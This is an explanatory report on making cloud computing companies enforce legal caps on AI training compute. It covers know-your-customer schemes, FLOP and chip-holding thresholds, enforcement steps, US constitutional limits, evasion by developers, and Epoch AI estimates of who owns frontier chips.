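# Cloud computing companies as enforcers of limits on AI training

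## How AI training is rented, and what a limit would ask of the provider

Cloud computing companies own large numbers of computers and rent them to customers over a network. Many AI developers train their models on these rented computers, so researchers and campaigners have proposed that cloud companies enforce a training cap, which is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train one AI model or may control at once. A cloud company would identify its customers, report unusually large jobs to a government and refuse service to anyone over the limit. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare this role to that of airlines and banks, which the law already requires to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away.

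To train a model, a developer runs it over a huge body of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The largest models require so much arithmetic that developers spread it over tens of thousands of specialized chips, linked by fast cables, for weeks or months. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that this makes computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Nobody can easily buy or run that many chips unnoticed. An owner can withhold a chip from a user, which nobody can do with a published algorithm, and chips and their hours of use are easy to count. They add that the argument weakens as chips and training methods improve, because reaching a given level of ability then takes less computing power.

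### Renting, leasing and owning

The smallest unit for rent is a virtual machine, a share of a server that the provider's software separates from other customers. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, a typical product page, lists machines from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum and about 90 seconds of setup. The company also rents out "bare metal", a whole physical server with a single tenant, which takes one to three days to prepare. Bare-metal customers usually install their own operating system, so the provider has little or no software between the customer and the chips. Shanghai Metals Market (2026), in *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"*, sorts retail rentals by commitment: on demand, preemptible (the provider may take the machine back at short notice), one year and three years.

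A frontier training run, one as large as those behind the most capable models of its time, is too big for this kind of retail rental. Its developer can lease a dedicated cluster, thousands of chips on one fast network that the provider reserves for that developer, often for years. The provider may be a hyperscaler, one of the few very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It may also be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that rents out mainly AI chips. A developer can also buy the chips and rent only a building, power and cooling from a data center landlord, or own everything, as Google and Meta do at many of their sites.

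Hyperscalers and neoclouds have the most direct control over a customer's computing. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of companies that rent out AI chips, tests each company's computing, networking, storage, monitoring and orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines). That list gives a fair idea of how much the provider runs for the customer. These providers can suspend an account, delete a virtual machine, disconnect a server or cut its power. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper on rented access to chips under export control, counts this as an advantage for regulators, because the provider supplies computing power as it is used and can stop at any time. A chip seller can't do this after shipping the chips. The provider of a dedicated cluster can also physically cut off the customer, but doing so may breach the contract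 that paid for the site.

A reseller rents computing power from one company and rents it to others, so it deals with the final customer and can close that customer's account. The company it rents from may know only the reseller, and if it cuts the reseller off, it cuts off all the reseller's customers. Massed Compute advertises to buyers who would rather avoid resellers: "We own the hardware, so you skip the middleman."

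A data center landlord controls the doors, electricity and cooling. It can cut power to a hall or lock a tenant out, but it has no user account to suspend and often can't tell what the tenant's chips are doing beyond how much power they draw. A landlord may also house a neocloud that rents to a reseller that rents to a developer. The landlord, which can cut the power, is then two contracts away from the reseller, which knows the developer's name.

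When a developer owns its chips and its building, there is no outside company to enforce a limit. Heim and colleagues try to close this gap by counting a firm that supplies computing power to itself as a provider, so that an AI company cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. The firm then has a provider's duties, but it is still policing itself. This problem is central for a cap on the largest domestic developers. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at hyperscalers or in close partnership with them, such as OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google.

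### Counting operations

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform from start to finish:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data, other chips or repairs.

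Export-control officials need a measure of the hardware itself, whatever anyone does with it. The US rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the advance toward AI far beyond human ability:

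TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use for comparison, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a cluster.

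A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 70 million chip-hours, since each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,500 chips, with a combined TPP of about 514 million.

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices the run costs roughly $190 million to $250 million. This is only a rough guide to scale, because neither price series measures deals for tens of thousands of chips at once. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero", so a newcomer might not find 32,500 chips at any listed price. The estimate also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that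 come before a final run.

### A cap on the run or a cap on the holding

Lawmakers could limit either the total FLOP of any one training run or the computing power one customer holds at one time, measured in chips or in aggregate TPP.

A provider knows how much hardware a customer holds, at least the part it supplies, because it bills each account for the machines assigned to it. To estimate the total FLOP of a run, it has to convert chip-hours using assumptions about utilization and number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its FLOP per hour double. Its TPP stays the same, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. A bill for 28 million H100-hours could therefore reflect a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilization, or one of 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits and 50% utilization, the values Scher and colleagues assume. The provider can always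 calculate a ceiling by supposing that every chip ran at full speed. It still has to establish that the hours went into training one model, rather than many small ones or answering users' questions with a finished one. Heim and colleagues think providers can likely develop methods for this from billing records and basic technical data, without reading the customer's code.

The cap on holdings is easier to administer but less precise. It also restricts companies that need many chips only to serve their users, and a developer can get around it by training for longer. Under the example's assumptions, a legislature would have to limit each customer to about 8,000 H100s to stop a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing within a year. That limit would restrict large AI services even if they trained nothing.

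Scher and colleagues limit both training runs and chip holdings. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it bans further training above 10^23. It also requires any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility open to monitoring. This limit on holdings is meant to make the limit on runs harder to evade. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, which is too slow to be much use to someone trying to cheat.

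### What pause proposals ask of cloud providers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training ever larger AI systems. Its April policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), recommends that governments make access to large amounts of AI computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and that they monitor how data centers in their territory use such power. The brief also asks for know-your-customer (KYC) checks by companies that provide large amounts of cloud computing. KYC is a duty, familiar from banking, to establish who a customer really is. The brief doesn't define "large" or set a FLOP threshold, although the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* mention a compute threshold as one way to decide which runs a pause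 would cover. The brief also notes that US export licensing applies only to certain destinations, so it does little to reveal an unauthorized large run inside the United States. Six months after the brief, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) set out a fuller design for the US government.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives cloud companies a smaller role, with government inspectors doing the checking. A run above 10^22 FLOP could start only after US and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing, and the treaty body would have access to the training code and data. Private companies could keep their data centers and go on renting out chips for permitted work, but they would host the inspectors. Scher and colleagues include the approach of *Governing Through the Cloud* only in an appendix, among the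 preparations that governments could begin now. They want inspectors mainly because robust checks on what a chip is doing probably require physical access to it. Rivals who distrust each other would also be unlikely to accept a company's word. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that restricts access to computing resources.

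Other thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists 10^24 from Trager and others and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. It also lists two legal thresholds, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Developers who crossed those legal thresholds took on extra duties, such as reporting, but could continue training. Under the example's assumptions and prices, the choice of threshold greatly changes the provider's task.

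| Total FLOP | Where the number appears | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins, Scher and colleagues | 7,000 | 3 | $19,000–25,000 |
| 10^24 | Ban begins, Scher and colleagues | 700,000 | 325 | $1.9–2.5 million |
| 10^25 | Extra duties, EU AI Act | 7 million | 3,250 | $19–25 million |
| 10^26 | Reporting, 2023 US executive order | 70 million | 32,500 | $190–250 million |

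With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a provider would need to watch a few very large accounts, but with a limit of 10^24 it would need to look for any customer with a few hundred chips and a budget of about $2 million. Far more companies could supply that many chips. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a government would have to keep lowering its limit to maintain the same effect, and the provider would have more customers to watch each time.

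### Five conditions

For cloud providers to enforce a cap, five things have to be true.

1. The runs that the cap limits take place on rented chips. A developer that trains in its own data centers has no provider to refuse it.
2. The provider can identify the customer. A name on an account is not enough if the customer is a reseller or a shell company, so the provider has to reach the beneficial owner, the person or company that in the end owns or controls the customer.
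3. The provider can recognize the workload, well enough to tell a large training run from other heavy use. A cap on total FLOP depends on this, while a cap on holdings can largely do without it.
4. Someone can add up a customer's use across providers. If a developer splits 32,500 chips evenly among four companies, each of them sees a customer with about 8,000. Both forms of cap fail at this point unless the companies report to a common register.
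5. The provider acts on what it knows, by refusing the customer or cutting it off. With a small foreign account that may cost little. With a leading domestic developer it could mean giving up the provider's largest contract, moving against a company in which it holds shares, or stopping its own research division.

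## The case for making cloud providers monitors and enforcers

In 2023 a US cloud company could rent out thousands of advanced AI chips with no legal duty to verify the customer's identity. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed to change that for the largest customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would find and identify the customers to whom a training cap might apply, but would not set a cap itself. They expected later safety rules to build on it.

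### Egan and Heim's scheme

A customer would come under the scheme when its total computing use, measured in FLOP, passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which they thought had cost about $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had used that much. The provider would keep a running total for each account from its billing records, with alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached 100% without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected that customers would rarely reach the threshold without the provider seeing it coming, because anyone who wants thousands of linked chips has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff in advance.

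The alerts give less notice as clusters grow. A run on 32,500 H100s that reaches a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days passes the 80% mark with 18 days left. The same run on 100,000 H100s passes it with fewer than six days left. A developer that divides the run evenly among three providers never sets off the 50% alert at any of them.

The running total also overstates the size of the largest run. Egan and Heim note that experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total use to two to four times the amount used for the training itself. A customer's total could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP when its largest run used between 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This does little harm if it only triggers an identity check, but a provider enforcing a cap would have to separate the run from the experiments before refusing anyone.

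For each covered customer, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. It would also record the date of birth, nationality and home address of key staff and of every beneficial owner. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury rule's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would compare these details with government registries, ask what the computing power is for and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would then watch for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project, or signs that a customer is training a model after saying it was only running a finished one.

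Large use alone would not lead to a report to the government. The provider would report customers that match a "high-risk" profile, and officials would write the profile. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs:

- a place on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that suppliers need a license to serve
- strong ties to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
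- a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need

The reports would go to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. That unit could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that violated the scheme, and regulators could fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for employees who report violations, and spot checks.

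Most of the warning signs suggest foreign involvement. A well-known American developer that ordered enough chips for its next ordinary increase in scale would probably show none of them. To enforce a cap on such companies, the government would need a simpler rule, such as requiring providers to report every customer above the limit.

### Why control rentals rather than sales

Export controls on AI chips traditionally apply when a company ships the chip. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, argues that rental is a better place to intervene. A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses, check the customer's identity throughout the contract, and cut off access at any time. A chip seller knows the first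 buyer and destination, but has little control over resale and none over how the chip is used.

Metering also lets a government concentrate on the largest users. Heim and Egan write that a few chips in China give nobody a strategic advantage, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster, so a ban on chip sales has to cover small purchases too. A cloud provider can leave small customers alone and question only those whose use approaches the threshold. For the same reason, Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They preferred to keep those customers on American machines, block any on the Entity List from exceeding the threshold, and widen the restrictions if a serious danger appeared. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computing power they rent to each region, since a sudden rise in small rentals might mean that developers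 were splitting up large projects.

This control lasts only while the customer keeps renting and the provider keeps cooperating, whereas refusing to sell a chip requires no further supervision. If a domestic cap imposed strict rules only on renters, the biggest developers would have one more reason to buy their own chips, and they can best afford to. A legislature would therefore have to cover company-owned clusters from the start.

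### Four roles

Heim, Egan and colleagues expanded the customer check into four roles for the provider: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects a developer's models and data from theft. This matters for a cap because a thief who copies a finished model gets the result of a large training run without doing one. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that security-conscious providers and customers could keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-funded hacking groups. They suggest governments set security standards for providers, as governments already do for data centers that hold health or defense data.

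Record keeping requires the least new technology. Providers already store customers' identities, payments, chip-hours and network data for their own purposes. A law would need to set what they must keep, for how long, and when officials may see it. Heim and colleagues would often have providers hold the records until an official has legal grounds to request them, but report some cases automatically, such as very large training runs.

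As a verifier, a cloud provider confirms who the customer is, estimates how much computing power a job has used and works out what kind of job it is. Engineering tests are needed to establish how reliably it can identify the kind of job. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they are doing, for example training several small models instead of one large one, and that the provider compare the declaration with chip use, network traffic and power consumption. The provider can't confirm finer details, such as which data went into a model, without seeing the customer's code or data. It would also need terms of service that tell customers what it measures.

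Enforcing limits is technically easy for cloud providers, which routinely close accounts, but most of the legal framework is missing. The US emergency-powers law that Heim and colleagues discuss covers dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies but doesn't establish continuing checks on them. Heim and colleagues conclude that the government would need new authority to have providers halt training runs. They also call for formal rules on who may use computing power at what scale, a channel between regulators and providers, and a way for developers to appeal.

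### From a query to a closed account

A cap is easiest to enforce before training starts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider withhold the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. The provider then only has to check a document, and there is no running job to interrupt. Frontier developers negotiate for their clusters well in advance, so there should be time for this.

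Heim and colleagues also describe what a provider could do about a customer that is already using the chips. The table lists these responses in order of severity.

| Step | What the provider does | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the customer to explain or document its use | Continues |
| Hold | Refuses more chips until the customer shows an approval | Continues at its present size |
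| Throttling | Slows access or takes back some of the chips | Takes longer |
| Suspension | Shuts down the workload during an investigation | Stops, but can resume |
| Termination | Closes the account and reports the customer | Ends at this provider |

Throttling works well for a cap on how many chips a customer can hold, because it brings the customer back under the limit. It can't by itself enforce a cap on total FLOP, because a run on half the chips reaches the same total in about twice the time. In that case, throttling mainly gives investigators more time.

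The last two steps can affect much more than the training run. A provider can take back machines or close an account, but Heim and colleagues say it can't act against one model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a developer trains new models and serves its users through the same account, closing that account also shuts down the service. A regulator dealing with a large domestic developer would probably want the training cluster under a separate account before it had to order either step.

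Heim and colleagues discuss pausing a training run but don't say what should happen to the partly trained model. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a set of files containing the model's current parameters and the other values needed to resume training. After a sudden stop, they lose only the work since the last checkpoint and can resume on suitable chips elsewhere. In a common training setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that to another data center in about 20 minutes.

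A stop order achieves little if the developer has a copy of the checkpoint and another provider will accept it. The checkpoint is also a usable model, and one from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the planned result. A law capping training compute would have to say whether the developer may keep the checkpoint, use it or train it further. The next provider would also need to know how many FLOP had already been used to train it, or the count would start again from zero.

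Heim and colleagues anticipate that a developer might cause this problem deliberately by training with one provider and moving to another before reaching the threshold. They propose monitoring how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total used. A customer whose cluster is fast enough to complete a reportable run would then stand out even if the customer left early.

### Confidentiality and the US Constitution

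Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work, and some of their products make looking impossible. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the provider even while the chips process it. Heim and colleagues therefore rely on measurements taken from outside the customer's workload. They hope the same hardware will eventually let a customer prove a single fact about a training run while keeping everything else secret, though nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use when they wrote.

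A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responds to the fear of surveillance in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The fellow argues that know-your-customer (KYC) rules would tell officials who is renting, not what is in the customer's files, and that banks already share such information. This is a fair answer about private content, but developers also worry about revealing the size and timing of their next training run, which are valuable secrets, particularly when the cloud provider sells competing models.

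Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, asks whether reporting duties would violate two parts of the US Constitution. One is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller has given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing purchases and use the same way. Encrypted training data is different, since the customer has taken steps to keep it from everyone, including the provider. Courts haven't settled whether the amendment protects such data, but Lu thinks recent rulings on cell phone data favor protection.

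The Fourth Amendment applies only to the government and those acting for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court decided that Google acted as a private party when it scanned for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report any it found but not to search for them. A law that ordered cloud companies to search training data would weaken the argument that they are acting privately. Lu adds that if software flags a training run and no employee reviews it, officials who then open the underlying data without a warrant may be conducting a new search. Appeals courts disagree on similar cases.

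The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under a test from the *Zauderer* case, the government may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if doing so is not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report a customer's name, chip use and training time would pass. Courts might be stricter about a requirement to judge whether a model could help attackers, because the provider would be giving an opinion. Lu considers an order to build a way around encryption the least defensible, because it would force the provider to write code that contradicts its promises. The best-known dispute over such an order, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended without a ruling after the FBI got into the phone at issue by other means.

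A cap based on chips or FLOP mainly requires information that Lu considers safe to demand. A less clear case is the provider's estimate of whether the computing hours were used to train one model, which is less certain than a billing record but more factual than a judgment about danger. A declaration from the developer would reduce the problem. Lu's analysis covers monitoring and reporting, so it doesn't address how a court would treat an order to stop a lawful company's training run.

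### Thresholds that age

In 2023, shortly before President Biden's executive order on AI, the technology newsletter Interconnected objected that falling training costs make a FLOP threshold too hard to set. It proposed that providers instead compare their customer lists with government blacklists and report suspicious new customers, whatever the size of the job. That might suit a rule against foreign adversaries, but it would not help enforce a cap on domestic developers, because their identities are already known and the concern is the scale of their training.

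Egan and Heim reply that officials should review the threshold regularly, lowering it as training becomes more efficient and possibly raising it if society gets better at handling the risks. In October 2023 they suggested setting it at the scale of GPT-4, but by December they supported the executive order's 10^26 FLOP, which left out every existing model.

An outdated cap does more harm than an outdated reporting threshold, because it allows the models it was meant to prevent rather than just causing the regulator to miss some reports. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, and a developer could do it in 90 days on about 1,200 H100s instead of 32,500. Regular revision would help the limits keep up with efficiency gains,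 but Lu points out a limitation it would not fix, which is that computing power is easy to measure but other features of a model may be better indicators of its danger.

### Small providers and large ones

Microsoft endorsed customer checks in its May 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, before Egan and Heim published their scheme. The report called the idea "KY3C", for know your cloud, your customers and your content. Egan and Heim saw the endorsement as goodwill that the government could use. Interconnected also saw self-interest, since new duties weigh most on small competitors and could strengthen the companies that asked for them. It still favored the checks, because the United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that mattered for AI, and the big ones already met the audit demands of their bank customers. Microsoft's endorsement is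 only modest evidence for a cap, because a company can welcome a duty to identify its customers and still oppose a duty to turn away the largest ones.

Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect cloud checks to cost far less, because very few customers would come near 10^26 FLOP. Their argument is persuasive at that threshold, but at 10^24 FLOP many smaller providers would have to do the checks too. Heim and colleagues accept that the rules could concentrate the market further, and suggest clear public standards and open-source tools to keep costs down.

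Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, wants to regulate the cloud partly because it is already too concentrated. His *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) offers a plan for legislation, and Vanderbilt Law School lists concentration and high switching costs among the market failures he identifies. The think-tank fellow, replying to Ramzanali's later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), supports his KYC proposal as a way to stop Chinese organizations from renting chips they can't legally buy.

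More competition among cloud providers makes enforcement harder, because regulators have more companies to supervise and lower switching costs let a customer refused by one provider move more easily to another. Ramzanali's two aims are compatible only if providers share what they know about large customers, and competition law can obstruct that sharing. Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance on what providers may exchange. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Their comment includes another option, in which each company reports only to the government, which would avoid most exchanges between competitors.

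### Moving abroad

A developer could also rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require the checks. Heim and Egan expected data-protection laws and the advantage of nearby data centers to limit such moves at first. Nearness matters when users are waiting for an answer but much less during training, so it would do little to stop a developer from moving a large training run abroad. Heim and Egan also warned that American cloud companies might transfer their foreign data centers to owners outside US jurisdiction.

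Their main remedy is for countries with many data centers to adopt the same rules. Egan and Heim's model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards. Heim and colleagues also suggest a possible "club", in which only countries that supervise their cloud companies can import the most advanced chips. This would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making those chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could seriously damage the US chip industry. A government can also apply the cap directly to its own developers wherever they train, although it would then depend on foreign providers to report training runs abroad.

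### When the provider and the developer are one company

Heim and colleagues recognize that a provider that owns a developer, or profits from the developer's success, has a strong reason to help hide its violations. For close partnerships, they suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules that keep the two businesses independent enough, and perhaps antitrust action against the closest ties. Providers might also need a license, which they could lose for false reporting. Heim and colleagues also consider having the regulator directly inspect developers that run their own data centers.

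These measures reduce the appeal of using cloud companies, which is that a few private firms, with records they already keep, spare the government much of the work. If inspectors have to visit the largest clusters anyway, the government saves work mainly on developers that rent from an independent company. How much that helps depends on how much frontier training those developers do.

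## Market measurements of who owns frontier computing power and how much is for rent

At the end of 2025, the five leading American AI developers rented about half of the computing power they used. The developers or their parent companies owned the other half, so no outside provider could have refused to supply it. These figures are based on estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that counts the world's AI chips from public evidence. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (xAI until it merged with SpaceX) at 0.62 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use and Meta rented perhaps 0.09 million, so about 3.0 million of the 6.1 million total was rented.

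Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A TPU v7, an AI chip that Google designs, counts as about 2.3.

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same answer. The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a rival, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owns by the share already installed (69%) and DeepMind's share of those (46%). The 46% involves a good deal of guesswork, and DeepMind's total could be anywhere between 1.0 and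 2.5 million. The rented share for all five developers is 54% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end.

### Counting chips and buildings

Chip owners rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and typical prices to estimate how many it has sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia regularly reports that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. To split that half, Epoch AI uses analysts' figures, such as the research firm Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending just as Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.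 It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies.

The count for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is better supported because the company is publicly traded and reports its capacity. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or about 1,470 watts per chip. For 2025 it reported only megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using the power needs of each newer generation. Including chips CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, the total came to about 852,000 H100-equivalents. At ordinary rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

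Sales figures don't show how many chips are in one place, so Epoch AI looks for large data centers in news reports and satellite images. The cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much heat the computers inside give off, and so how much power they use. Dividing that power by the power per chip gives a chip count. Permits provide a check, because backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their size. Epoch AI estimated that seven towers at a Google building in Omaha provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the type of cooling and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

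### How few companies own the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other hyperscalers.

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though developers may have done larger ones since without disclosing them. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization would take about 162,500 H100s. Epoch AI's site-by-site table shows 18 data centers with at least 160,000 H100-equivalents by mid-June 2026, roughly enough for such a run at each site.

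| Owner | All AI chips, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Frontier-size sites, June 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 1.40 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.30 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Others and unknown | 4.35 | 0.28 |
| Total | 20.0 | 6.30 |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own 13.25 million of the 20 million, or 66%. At frontier-size sites, they own 4.67 million of 6.30 million, or 74%. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made these counts, so a regulator of cloud companies would want figures that exclude it. The four largest owners that rent out chips are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own 60% of all chips. At frontier-size sites, SpaceXAI takes Oracle's place in the top four, and the four own 67% of the capacity. These percentages include the chips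 that the companies keep for their own use.

Six companies own 96% of the capacity at the 18 sites, and that is few enough to supervise. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and co-authors, is the usual baseline for cluster data. In its dataset, the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. These shares appear to have changed little since, though differing methods limit the comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

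Scale has changed far more. The largest site in February 2025 was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The largest in late 2026 is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.475 million according to Epoch AI. Pilz and co-authors cautioned that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many are available remotely. Ownership doesn't determine who uses it either. SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 for all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

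### Rented, shared and self-owned sites

The June table also lists the users of most sites, so the 18 largest can be sorted by how a developer gets access.

| Who uses the site | Sites | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own AI lab | Four of Meta's, four of Google's | 2.20 | 35% |
| The owner and outside developers | Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, Fairwater Wisconsin and Goodyear; SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 1.96 | 31% |
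| One outside developer | Amazon's New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland; Oracle's Abilene; SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 | 1.86 | 30% |
| Unknown | DayOne's Nusajaya, Malaysia | 0.28 | 4% |
| Any paying customer | None listed | 0 | 0% |

The first row is probably too high. Epoch AI lists DeepMind as the only user of Google's sites, but Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Anthropic may also share Amazon's two Mississippi sites, Madison and Ridgeland, with others.

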